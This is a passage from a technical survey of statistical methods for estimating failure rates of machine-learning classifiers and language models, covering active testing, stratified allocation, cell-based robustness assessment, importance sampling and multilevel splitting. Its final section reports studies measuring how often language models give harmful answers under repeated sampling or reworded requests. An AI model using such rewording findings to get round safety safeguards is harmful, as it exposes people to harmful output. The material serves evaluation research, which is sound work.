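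The techniques differed much more in how many failures they found. With 200 labels on MNIST and confidence as the score, random sampling found 15 failures on average, Neyman allocation found 38, and selection in proportion to one minus the confidence found 70. This last technique's estimates on MNIST did not differ significantly in accuracy from those of random sampling, which fits the calculation for road signs.

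### Active testing

Active testing uses a second model, here called the guide model, to decide which inputs to label. For each unlabelled input, the guide model assigns a probability to each possible answer. The tester uses these probabilities to calculate the expected loss of the model under test on each input, and selects inputs with a high expected loss more often. Jannik Kossen and colleagues introduced the method in 2021.

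The tester draws each input at most once, so the weights need a small adjustment. Let M be the number of labels, ℓ_m the loss on the m-th input, and q_m the probability of choosing that input from those still unlabelled. The levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE), in which "risk" means average loss, is

R̂ = (1/M) Σ v_m ℓ_m

v_m = 1 + [(N − M) / (N − m)] × [1 / ((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1]

If every remaining input is equally likely to be chosen, all the weights v_m are 1 and the estimate is an ordinary average. If the pool is much larger than the number of labels, v_m is close to 1/(N q_m), as in the weighted estimate of p. If the tester labels the entire pool, every weight is again 1, so the result is exact.

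Early versions of active testing retrained the guide model as new labels arrived, which takes a lot of computation for a large language model. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, instead put a few labelled examples in the guide model's prompt and then leave it unchanged. They tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, on four tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews and of financial news, detecting hate speech, and telling subjective from objective sentences. The pools held between 2,200 and 10,000 texts, and the budgets ran up to 400 labels. The squared error of the estimate was typically 32% lower than with random sampling. Since squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, active testing needs about a third fewer labels to reach the same error.

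A small guide model was often enough, and the 7-billion-parameter model worked well for testing a model ten times its size. Selecting inputs by the guide model's own uncertainty also worked, so the tester did not need to run the large model on the whole pool. On MMLU, a harder set of multiple-choice questions, active testing still beat random sampling in most cases, but not when testing the largest model with examples in its prompt.

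These savings apply to the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. A single confident mistake can produce a very large logarithmic loss, while every failure adds the same amount to p. A tester can use LURE to estimate p by setting the loss to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, but the 32% saving may not carry over.

### Guide models that are confidently wrong

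The greatest danger in active testing is that the guide model assigns a low risk of failure to an input on which the model under test fails. The input then has a tiny selection probability and, if the tester draws it, a huge weight.

Suppose a guide model for the road-sign pool is wrong in this way about only 100 of the 1,840 failures, and gives each of them a hundredth of the average selection probability. In 3,000 draws, the tester has about a 0.3% chance of drawing any of them. Almost every test misses them and gives a slightly low estimate. In the rare test that includes one, that failure adds 0.033 to the estimate, 18 times the true p. The estimate is still unbiased, but these 100 failures alone make its variance more than five times that of random sampling. The tester is unlikely to notice the problem by repeating the test, since most repetitions would miss these failures too.

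Several of the experiments show this problem.

- In the DeepSample study, one technique produced occasional extreme estimates when it drew failures on which the network had been confident. For two of the three MNIST networks, its error was larger with 800 labels than with 50.
- Berrada and colleagues found that active testing did badly on film reviews when the 70-billion-parameter model guided a test of itself. The cause was wrong labels. Both the guide and the tested model were confident of the right answer, so a wrong label produced a large loss on an input with a low selection probability. Of the 136 reviews with the highest losses, 67% had wrong labels, and removing all 136 solved the problem. The smaller guide model had worked well even with the wrong labels.
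- Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, found that LURE was less accurate than random sampling on two image datasets, probably because the guide model predicted the losses poorly.

A common safeguard is to make some of the draws purely random. If a fifth of the draws are random, no weight can exceed five, and the 100 hidden failures contribute less than a twentieth as much to the variance as before. However, fewer draws then follow the guide model, which reduces the gain when its predictions are good.

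### Approximate Neyman allocation for language models

Stratified sampling protects better, because the guide model only sorts inputs into groups and every input in a group has the same weight. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use stratified sampling to test language models that write out full answers. They first tried LURE with two measures of the guide model's uncertainty, and neither version beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to a frequent mismatch between the questions that are hard for the guide model and those that are hard for the tested model.

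Their own method has four steps.

1. The guide model answers every question ten times.
2. The tester calculates how much the answers vary in meaning, a quantity called semantic entropy. Questions that always get the same answer form one group, and the rest form four groups of equal size, ordered by entropy.
3. Each group receives labels in proportion to N_h(√(c_h(1 − c_h)) + 0.75). Here N_h is the number of questions in the group, and c_h is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one.
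4. The tester labels random questions from each group and combines the groups' failure rates as in ordinary stratified sampling.

The square root replaces the unknown σ_h. It can't exceed 0.5, so with the added 0.75 the method never samples one group at more than 5/3 times the rate of another, whereas exact Neyman allocation in the road-sign example samples snowy signs at more than 15 times the rate of daylight signs. The method keeps the weights small but gives up some of the possible gain.

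Liu and colleagues measured how many labels each method needed to reach the same squared error. They used Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the guide was a smaller or weaker model from the same family.

| Benchmark | Questions in the pool | Model tested | Random labels | Labels with the method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 3,000 | Qwen-3.5 9B | 200 | 144 | 28% |
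| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning) | 12,032 | Qwen-3.5 4B | 340 | 266 | 22% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 27% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | 4,329 | Qwen-3-VL 4B | 80 | 68 | 15% |

A better allocation of labels could have reduced the error only slightly further. In a separate experiment on MMLU-Redux, with budgets from 50 to 800 labels, the method's squared error averaged 83.7% of that of random sampling, compared with 82.8% for exact Neyman allocation, which used the true σ_h of the same groups. Further improvement would have to come from groups that separate right answers from wrong ones more sharply. All four benchmarks have answers that a program can check against a key, and Liu and colleagues leave open-ended answers to future work.

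### Prediction-powered active testing

A tester can also use cheap predicted labels to correct the estimate itself. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues assume that another model, the proxy labeller, can label the whole pool at little cost. Its labels may be wrong, so simply trusting them would bias the estimate. Instead, the tester calculates a proxy loss ℓ̃ for every input by comparing the tested model's output with the proxy label. The average proxy loss over the pool, R̃, is then known exactly. If the selected inputs have a higher average proxy loss than the pool, the sample is probably harder than the pool, and the tester lowers the estimate accordingly:

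R̂ = (1/M) Σ v_m [ℓ_m − λ(ℓ̃_m − R̃)]

λ sets the strength of the correction, and λ = 0 gives LURE. The correction averages to zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. For given selection probabilities, the best λ reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² times that of LURE, where ρ is the correlation between the LURE estimate and the correction. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also change the selection rule to favour inputs whose true loss is likely to differ from what the correction predicts.

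The experiments used 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions, on four tables of numerical data and several image datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the median squared error was 0.0013 for random sampling, 0.0025 for LURE, and 0.0001 for the new method with λ = 0.5. Active statistical inference, an earlier method that also uses predicted labels, did equally well. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the new method with λ = 1 did only about as well as random sampling.

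Such gains require the proxy labeller's error rate to be low relative to the failure rate it helps to measure. Suppose the tester draws road signs at random and uses a second network as the proxy labeller, with errors unrelated to the classifier's. If the second network misreads 0.1% of signs, the best λ reduces the variance by about 65%. If it misreads 1%, its mistakes cause most of the disagreements between the two networks, and the best reduction is about 15%. Using λ = 1 in that case would make the variance more than five times as large.

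Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also derive confidence intervals, which contained the true average loss about as often as intended in their experiments. These intervals rely on a normal approximation, so they are unreliable when failures are rare. The exact binomial bound does not apply to weighted results, so it cannot replace them there.

### Finding failures and estimating their rate

The largest recent comparison confirms that finding failures and estimating their rate require different selection rules. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 rules on handwritten digits, film reviews, Android apps and steering angles, with budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels. Some pools contained only ordinary test data. Others had changed class proportions, or took half their inputs from a shifted distribution,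 such as corrupted images, adversarial examples or newer apps.

For classifiers, distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) was the best rule for finding failures. It selects inputs that produce internal activations far from those of training examples in the predicted class and close to those of another class. On average, 105 of the 125 inputs it selected were failures, compared with about 59 for rules based on the classifier's uncertainty and 16 for random selection. Random selection was best for estimating accuracy, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, followed closely by two rules that select a diverse set of inputs. The uncertainty rules were off by about 36 points and DSA by 73. These rankings changed little from one kind of shift to another.

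Four of the rules were designed to estimate accuracy, but none beat random selection on the classifiers. The comparison seems unfair to DeepEST, whose average error was 22.7 points. On one MNIST network with a true failure rate of 5%, about 30% of the inputs that DeepEST selected were failures, and its reported error was 26 points. That error is close to the difference between the two rates, which suggests that the study used the plain failure rate of the selected inputs without applying DeepEST's weights. If so, the 22.7 points measure the bias that those weights are meant to remove.

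## Adding up failure probabilities over small regions of the input space

The road-sign classifier's failure probability, p, is each sign type's share of demands multiplied by that type's failure probability, summed over the three types. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) applies the same sum to thousands of tiny regions of the input space, called cells, and Dong and colleagues extend the method to larger images. If a cell is small enough, every input in it should have the same right answer, so the tester can use one input's label to test the classifier on any number of artificial variants in that cell without paying anyone to label them.

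Let Qᵢ be the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and pᵢ the failure probability inside that cell. Then

p = Σ Qᵢ pᵢ

This holds exactly for any division of the input space. The difficulty lies in estimating Qᵢ and pᵢ.

### Robustness as evidence of reliability

Calculating p as a sum requires the probability of a wrong answer within each cell, which worst-case robustness results do not provide. Dong and colleagues compare the two kinds of evidence on one handwritten digit from MNIST and one photograph from CIFAR-10. A formal verification tool could not prove that the network's answer was stable around either image, although sampling gave very different failure probabilities of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ around the digit and 0.42 around the photograph.

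### Four steps on points in a square

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on a task that Siemens set for students in 2021. Each input is a point in the unit square, and its correct label is red or green, as if a sensor had reduced a traffic light to two numbers. The students had to justify an upper bound on the probability that a classifier mislabels the next point.

1. Cut the square into cells. The smallest distance between a red and a green point in the data is 0.004013, where distance means the larger of the differences in the two coordinates. Dong and colleagues use cells with sides of 0.004, so no cell can contain collected points of both colours. This gives 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells.
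2. Estimate the probability of each cell by kernel density estimation. This method places a smooth bump, the kernel K, on each of the n collected points and averages the bumps. In d dimensions, the estimated density at x is (1/(n hᵈ)) Σ K((x − Xⱼ)/h), where Xⱼ is the j-th point and h, the bandwidth, sets the width of the bumps. Qᵢ is the density at the centre of the cell multiplied by the cell's area. Refitting the density to random resamples of the data shows how uncertain each Qᵢ is.
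3. Estimate the failure probability inside each cell. The tester draws random points from the cell and counts how often the classifier's answer differs from the cell's label. That label comes from the collected points in the cell. If later data put both colours in one cell, the tester sets pᵢ to 1. If the cell has no collected points, its label is the answer that the classifier itself gives most often there.
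4. Combine the estimates. The estimate of p is the sum of the products Qᵢ pᵢ, and its variance is

Σ [ pᵢ² V(Qᵢ) + Qᵢ² V(pᵢ) + V(Qᵢ) V(pᵢ) ]

where V is the variance of an estimate. The 97.5% upper bound is the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of this variance.

The second step needs no labels, so the operational profile is easier to estimate than the failure probability. When the profile changes, an assessor can also replace the Qᵢ and keep the pᵢ.

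### The extension to images

Images have far too many possible cells. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and dividing each pixel's range in two would already give about 10²³⁶ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers (8 for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10) and reconstructs the image from them. They estimate the density of the compressed images. They then turn each compressed image back into pixels and define a region around the resulting image, in which every pixel can change by up to 0.3 for MNIST or 0.1 for CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both limits are less than half the smallest distance between classes.

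Compression makes density estimation possible, but a good estimate can still require a lot of data. In the standard theory of kernel density estimation, halving the mean squared error takes about 3 times as much data in 2 dimensions, 8 times as much in 8, and 32 times as much in 16.

The tester can afford to examine only k of the regions, chosen at random. Within each one, multilevel splitting, a sampling method for rare events, estimates the failure probability. The estimate of p is a weighted average,

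p̂ = Σ wᵢ pᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the estimated density at the centre of region i. Its variance is

(1/(k − 1)) [ Σ wᵢ pᵢ² / Σ wᵢ − p̂² ]

Dong and colleagues suggest that formal verification could replace sampling if the tester conservatively counts the unproved part of a region as failing. This would not help much with images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if a tool proved that the model's answer stays the same throughout a box 99% as wide as the region in every dimension, the box would cover only 0.99⁷⁸⁴ of the region's volume, or about 0.04%.

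### Seven assumptions

The method rests on seven assumptions, which serve three purposes.

- Right answers: some minimum distance separates the classes, and the data are sufficient to estimate it. All inputs in a cell smaller than that distance have the same right answer. In every cell, the classifier does better than random guessing.
- The operational profile: the collected data are a fair sample of it, and inputs are spread evenly within each cell.
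- Uncertainty: the errors in all the Qᵢ and pᵢ are independent. For images, the choice of which regions to examine causes so much of the uncertainty that the errors in the individual estimates are negligible.

The minimum distance is hard to establish because the smallest distance found in a sample can only shrink as more data arrive, and Siemens guarantees only that the two classes do not overlap, so they could touch. Dong and colleagues propose monitoring the distance during use and redrawing the cells if it changes.

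They suggest reweighting the data or adding simulated inputs when the data do not represent the profile, as with training data balanced across classes. This requires knowledge of the application. Within a cell, real changes in light or weather do not look like independent noise in every pixel. Zhao and colleagues search for adversarial examples that users are likely to encounter. They suggest scoring how natural each variant looks and using the score in place of the unknown profile inside the cell.

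### Results on three synthetic datasets

Besides the Siemens task, Dong and colleagues test the method on two more sets of points in a square, one sparse and one dense. The equal-weight average in the table is the mean of the pᵢ over all cells and ignores the operational profile. The last column is a recalculation.

| Dataset | Test error | Equal-weight average of pᵢ | Estimate of p | Column headed "variance" | Printed 97.5% bound | Bound if that column held variances |
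|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens task | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 | 0.000004 | 0.004899 | 0.0088 |
| Sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 | 0.000014 | 0.008319 | 0.0156 |
| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 | 0.000002 | 0.005252 | 0.0080 |

The printed bounds follow from the formula only if the column headed "variance" holds standard deviations. For the Siemens task, adding 1.96 × 0.000004 to the estimate gives the printed 0.004899, while adding 1.96 × √0.000004 gives 0.0088. The heading is probably wrong, because a variance of 0.000004 would be implausibly large. With the bandwidth of 0.2 that Dong and colleagues use, no cell can have more than about four times the average probability, so the variance of the sum would be below 4 × 10⁻⁷ even if the standard error of every Qᵢ were as large as Qᵢ itself. The 2021 version has the same column.

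On the Siemens task, the estimate of p is higher than the equal-weight average because more inputs fall near the boundary between the colours, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes. The sparse dataset has a nearly flat profile, so its two figures are almost equal.

### Why the bound is below the observed error

On all three datasets, the upper bound on p is lower than the error rate on the test set, by a factor of 3.7 for the Siemens task. Dong and colleagues attribute the low averages to the classifiers' robustness and describe their estimate as a middle point between the average and the test error.

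This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the data represent the operational profile. If the test points also come from that profile, their error rate estimates p directly. Suppose the 0.0180 came from 18 errors in 1,000 test points. The exact binomial method would then give a lower limit of about 0.011 at 97.5% confidence, more than twice the cell model's upper bound.

Underestimated variance cannot explain the gap. The errors in the Qᵢ are not independent, because a bandwidth of 0.2 spans fifty cells and neighbouring cells share almost all their data. But dependence among 62,500 terms can increase the standard deviation of their sum by a factor of at most √62,500, or 250, and even then the bound would be only about 0.007. So either the estimate itself is too low or the test points come from a different distribution.

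The most likely cause is the labelling of empty cells. When a cell contains no data, the method treats the classifier's most common answer there as the right answer. If the classifier mislabels every point in the cell, the method records a failure probability of 0 instead of 1. If it mislabels 90% of the points, the method records 0.1 instead of 0.9. Apart from sampling error, this mistake can only lower the estimate, because the most common answer is at least as common as the right one.

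Many cells are probably empty. If 10,000 points were spread evenly over 62,500 cells, about 85% of the cells would contain none. The labels in the other cells come from training points, and the classifier gets 99.95% of those right. The method therefore has independent labels mainly where the classifier has already learned the answer, and relies on the classifier's own predictions elsewhere. This could explain why the test error is almost ten times the estimate on the sparse data but only 1.5 times on the dense data.

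The method assumes that the classifier beats random guessing in every cell, which is meant to prevent wrong labels. With two classes this is enough, because the right answer must then have the majority. With ten classes, a classifier could be right on 20% of a cell, twice the rate of guessing, and give the same wrong answer on the other 80%. The assumption also assumes away the failures that matter most. If the road-sign classifier consistently misreads a particular kind of snowy sign, and the data contain no labelled example nearby, the method counts those misreadings as correct.

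Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong if such regions exist, and suggest paying people to label more cells. This could take as many labels as testing the classifier directly. Suppose the tester wants 95% confidence that wrongly labelled cells add no more than 0.001 to p. The tester could draw cells according to their probabilities and have a person check each label, but would need 2,995 checks without finding a wrong label. A random test with 2,995 labelled inputs and no failures would support the same bound on p itself, without using cells.

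Nobody outside Siemens can compare the estimate with the true p, because the process that generated the data is unpublished. None of the 32 teams in the challenge could justify a bound that met the target of one dangerous misclassification in 1,000. In more than half the cases, the error rate on new data was higher than the team had estimated.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Dong and colleagues test two networks on each image dataset, one trained normally and one trained on adversarially perturbed images to make it more robust.

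| Dataset and training | Test error | Estimate of p |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 0.0235 | 0.00047 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.0212 | 0.00018 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 0.0854 | 0.315 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.1628 | 0.097 |

Adversarial training lowers the estimated failure probability on both datasets, even though it nearly doubles the test error on CIFAR-10. The normally trained CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 8.5% of ordinary test images, but its estimated failure probability is 31.5% because most of the method's test inputs contain pixel noise. That estimate would apply to real use only if users' images contained such noise.

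On MNIST, the estimate for the normally trained network is about one-fiftieth of the test error. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to a very uneven operational profile, in which a few regions have most of the weight. But if the test images are a fair sample of that profile, they should already reflect its unevenness.

The weighted average seems to count the profile twice. The regions surround collected images, so common kinds of image already have more regions. Weighting each region by its density then favours the common kinds a second time. Weights of this kind would be correct if the tester drew regions evenly from the whole space. In the road-sign example, suppose each of the three types occupies an equal volume of the compressed space and is spread evenly within it. The density weights are then proportional to the types' shares of demands, and the average becomes

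(0.95² × 0.001 + 0.049² × 0.01 + 0.001² × 0.4) / (0.95² + 0.049² + 0.001²) ≈ 0.0010

The true failure probability is 0.00184. Night rain and snow together account for almost half the classifier's failures but now contribute less than 3% of the estimate. If the misread MNIST digits are also unusual, the same error would explain much of the gap.

Uneven weights also make the variance formula's result too small, because it divides by k − 1 as if every region contributed equally. A common approximation replaces k with (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ². If 1% of the regions shared all the weight equally, this expression would equal k/100, and the standard error would be about ten times what the formula gives.

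The 2021 version examined only the highest-ranked cells and estimated p at 0.0365 for MNIST, 77 times the later figure, and 0.234 for CIFAR-10. The networks may account for some of the MNIST difference, but both versions aim to measure the same quantity on the same dataset, so the choice and weighting of regions probably matter a great deal. The estimates may still help developers compare two networks under identical settings, but they are not yet sound evidence that a network meets a numerical safety target.

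### Underwater vehicles and later uses

Dong and colleagues apply the image method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects objects such as pipes and oil barrels. The vehicle uses the YOLOv3 network to detect six kinds of object. The researchers first use a safety analysis to trace how a misclassification could bring the vehicle too close to equipment. They then compress each image to 8 numbers and examine regions in which each pixel can change by up to 0.06. Adversarial training reduces the network's mean average precision from 0.92 to 0.85, but it also lowers the estimate of p. The researchers do not compare this estimate with a failure rate counted over missions, and they set no numerical target because there are no suitable records of how well human divers do the same work.

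In a second case study, a real ground robot has to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training cuts the mean average precision from 0.99 to 0.80, and Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the network less reliable.

The cell method was also checked on CORONET, a tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. CORONET uses a decision tree with 11 inputs. The method's result agreed with an ordinary simulation of 100,000 samples, which is evidence that the sampling and arithmetic are correct, but does not show whether the method can find the right answer in a region without data.

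A later application by Dong, Zhao and colleagues, *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, assesses a network that steers an underwater vehicle into a docking cage. Each demand is a docking attempt, and each cell is a small set of starting states. For each set, a verification tool calculates bounds on every path the vehicle could take and checks whether any path enters an unsafe area. The positions of the vehicle and the obstacles determine what counts as a crash, so the method doesn't need human labels or a majority vote.

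The researchers sampled 500 starting states in a real water tank. Their estimate of reliability was lower than the one from testing individual paths, because a set of paths counts as unsafe if any part of it might be unsafe. The bounds on a set of paths can also become too wide to be useful. With the original verification tool, the bounds covered all the safe and unsafe areas, so the researchers had to tighten the calculation before using it.

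## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures are so rare that even a large random test will probably contain none. If a tester estimates a small failure probability p from n independent tests, the standard error as a fraction of p is about 1/√(np). Reducing this relative error to 10% takes about 100 expected failures, or 100/p tests, which is 10 million tests when p is 0.00001. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule for engineering simulations, where estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ takes 10ʳ⁺² samples. Showing only that p is below 0.00001 takes about 300,000 failure-free tests, which is still more than most testers can label.

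Failures this rare matter when a system handles enough demands. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people now use language models so much that events almost impossible to observe in testing will occur at a non-negligible rate after release.

Importance sampling and multilevel splitting can cut the number of tests needed by a factor of several hundred or more. Both generate their own inputs, so the tester needs a simulator or some other known distribution of inputs. A simulator also removes the need for human labels, because the program that places a sign in the scene can also record which sign it is.

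### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a distribution g(x) under which failures are more common than under the operational profile Q(x), and then corrects for the difference. Multiplying and dividing by g(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

p = Σ Q(x) F(x) = Σ g(x) [Q(x) / g(x)] F(x)

The right side is the average of F(x) Q(x)/g(x) over inputs drawn from g, so the estimate from n draws is

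p̂ = (1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) Q(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ)

This is the weighting that testers use to choose inputs from a fixed pool, applied to newly generated inputs. The estimate is unbiased if g(x) is above zero for every input that can occur in use and make the model fail. Its variance is

(1/n) [ Σ Q(x)² F(x) / g(x) − p² ]

The variance is zero if g(x) = Q(x)F(x)/p, the operational profile restricted to failures. Every draw is then a failure with a weight of exactly p, so one draw would be enough. Nobody can use this distribution directly, because writing it down requires knowing p, but practical methods try to approximate it.

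Suppose engineers have improved the road-sign classifier until it fails only on extremely dark simulated images. The simulator draws the darkness x of each image from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the classifier fails when x exceeds 4.265, which happens with probability 0.00001. If the tester moves the mean to 4.265, half of the images fail. The tester then needs about 480 draws, instead of 10 million, to estimate the original failure probability with a standard error of 10% of its value.

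### Cross-entropy adaptation

Testers rarely know in advance where the failures are. The cross-entropy method searches for a good g within a family of distributions g(x; v), such as normal distributions with different means. It looks for the parameters v that minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, between the ideal distribution and g. This is equivalent to maximising

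Σ Q(x) F(x) ln g(x; v)

If g is normal with a fixed spread, its best mean is the average of the failing inputs, weighted by how often they occur in use. The first sample usually contains no failures to average, so the method moves g toward them in stages.

1. Draw inputs from the current g, starting with the operational profile, and score how close the model comes to failing on each.
2. Keep the tenth of the inputs that come closest.
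3. Weight each of these by Q(x)/g(x), and move the mean of g to their weighted average.
4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the draws are failures. Update g once more using only those failures, then estimate p from fresh draws.

In the dark-image example, the mean moves from 0 to about 1.8, then 3.3, then 4.5. Reaching a 10% standard error with the last distribution again takes about 480 draws, in addition to those used in the search.

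The basic method discards nine tenths of its draws at each stage. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, describe an improved version that uses every draw by replacing the sharp line between failure and success with a smooth curve. They add a second distribution that produces extreme inputs more often, and reduce its share as the search proceeds. This helps when p is very small, because a search that uses a distribution with thin tails may need many stages to reach the failures.

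### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting leaves the input distribution as it is and divides the rare event into steps. Let s(x) be a score that rises as the model comes closer to failing, with failure at the last of k increasing levels L₁ to L_k. Then

p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_k | s ≥ L_{k−1})

A failure probability of 0.00001 can be estimated as the product of five factors of 0.1, one for each level on the way to failure. The tester draws N inputs from the profile and sets the first level so that a tenth of them reach it. The tester replaces the rest with copies of the inputs that reached the level, then moves each copy through a series of small random steps. The rule for these steps preserves the original distribution above the level and rejects any step that would fall below it. The tester repeats this at each new level until the inputs reach failure.

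In the ideal case, the N inputs at each level are independent. The estimate of each factor then has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1N), or 9/N, and the variances for the five levels add up to 45/N. A standard error of 10% requires 45/N = 0.01, so N is 4,500. The five levels together need 22,500 samples.

| Failure probability | Plain sampling | Multilevel splitting, ideal case |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 100,000 | 8,100 |
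| 10⁻⁵ | 10 million | 22,500 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1 billion | 44,100 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 100 billion | 72,900 |

The real cost is higher, because copies of the same input remain similar unless they take many steps.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) introduced this technique to neural-network testing. It estimated the probability that a random perturbation of a single image would change the network's answer. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes this probability as a metric of statistical robustness. Dong and colleagues use the same technique inside each small region of their cell method.

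Importance sampling was already being used in driving simulation by then. In 2016, Ding Zhao and colleagues used it to test automated vehicles in lane-change scenarios. In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles in a simulation to create dangerous situations more often, and reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

### Missed failure regions

Suppose the classifier also fails on overexposed images, those with x below −4.265, so the true failure probability is 0.00002. A tester who knows only about the dark images still draws from the normal distribution with mean 4.265, which produces an overexposed failure about 7 times in 10¹⁸ draws. The estimate will be close to 0.00001, half the true value, with a reported standard error of 10%. As with a guide model that is confidently wrong, repeating the test would not reveal the mistake, because overexposed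 failures almost never appear in the sample. If one did appear, it would have a weight of about 10¹².

The usual safeguard is to take some of the draws from the original profile, but this is unlikely to find the missing region. If 1,000 of 10,000 draws came from the profile, they would have a 1% chance of including an overexposed failure.

Splitting and cross-entropy adaptation can also miss failure regions when they search on their own. For example, if slightly dark images come closer to failing than slightly bright ones, all the surviving inputs may be dark after a few levels. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) describes this problem in methods that combine nested levels with a single sampling distribution. Each update follows the most promising sample, so the distribution can settle on one failure region and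 neglect the rest. The paper's method uses several distributions at once.

Their later method, FAMIS, trains a mixture of distributions and penalises components that overlap. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026) reports tests of FAMIS on simple mathematical functions with known answers. In one test, two inputs have standard normal distributions, and a failure occurs when the absolute value of their product is at least 10. The four separate failure regions are equal in size and have a total probability of 0.0000108. The table shows the typical relative error over 100 runs.

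| Draws per training round | Two components | Four components |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 49% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 42% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 38% | 1.4% |

An estimate that covered only two of the four regions would be 50% too low, which is close to the errors in the second column. Adding two components reduced the error much more than taking twenty times as many draws. With four components and 100 draws per round, the method used about 72,000 evaluations, while plain sampling would have needed about 200 million for the same error. But Helal and Elvira knew the number of failure regions, which is unknown for an image classifier, and their inputs had two dimensions rather than thousands.

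A tester can check for failure regions that the search missed by drawing random samples from the simulator, independently of the search. If 300,000 draws contain no failures outside the known regions, the 95% upper bound on the probability of such a failure is 0.00001. This takes far more computation than the search did, but simulated images come with labels.

### Errors in the simulator

The 10% standard error covers only the randomness of the draws, not any difference between the simulator and the road. Simulating more images would reduce the standard error but not the error caused by that difference. For example, if the darkness of real images has a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, the probability of exceeding 4.265 is about 0.00005, five times the estimate.

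The tester could measure the spread on 1,000 real images. The measured standard deviation would have a standard error of about 2%, and an error of that size changes p by roughly half. The estimate still assumes that darkness follows a normal distribution more than four standard deviations from its mean, where 1,000 images contain no data. The simulated images must also make the classifier fail in the same way as real ones, which the tester can check only by photographing some very dark signs.

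### Rare outputs of language models

For a language model, rare failures can come from unusual inputs or from the random choice of words in the output. Parulekar and Liu (2026) study rare inputs in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of input text. For each of 256 rare tokens (words or parts of words), they estimated the probability that a random input would make that token the model's first choice. Earlier runs on about 4.3 billion random inputs gave reference values for these probabilities, ranging from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would be the first choice only about four times in that many inputs, so its reference value has a standard error of nearly 50%.

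Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. An older method, which recombines parts of the model's internal states as if they were independent, avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu developed a method that applies splitting to the internal states. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered, and some were far too low. They traced the worst of these to a fitted distribution of internal states that matched the real one poorly. An assessor who worries more about underestimating a risk than overestimating it may prefer the older method.

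In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) study a model's random outputs to a fixed query. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of the requests. They matched the estimates from 10,000 samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by sampling from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often and reweighting the results.

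That comparison can confirm probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴. Some estimates are much smaller, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² from 1,000 samples, and nobody has checked those by direct sampling. Another language model judges which answers are harmful, and if it wrongly flags even one harmless answer in a million, its false flags would far outnumber harmful answers that rare.

The results also depend strongly on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence of how the model will respond when users phrase the same request differently.

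*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) presents an alternative that samples from the original model instead of an altered one. During generation, it shifts sampling effort to the most informative incomplete answers. Using the original model avoids the risk that an altered model almost never produces some kinds of failure.

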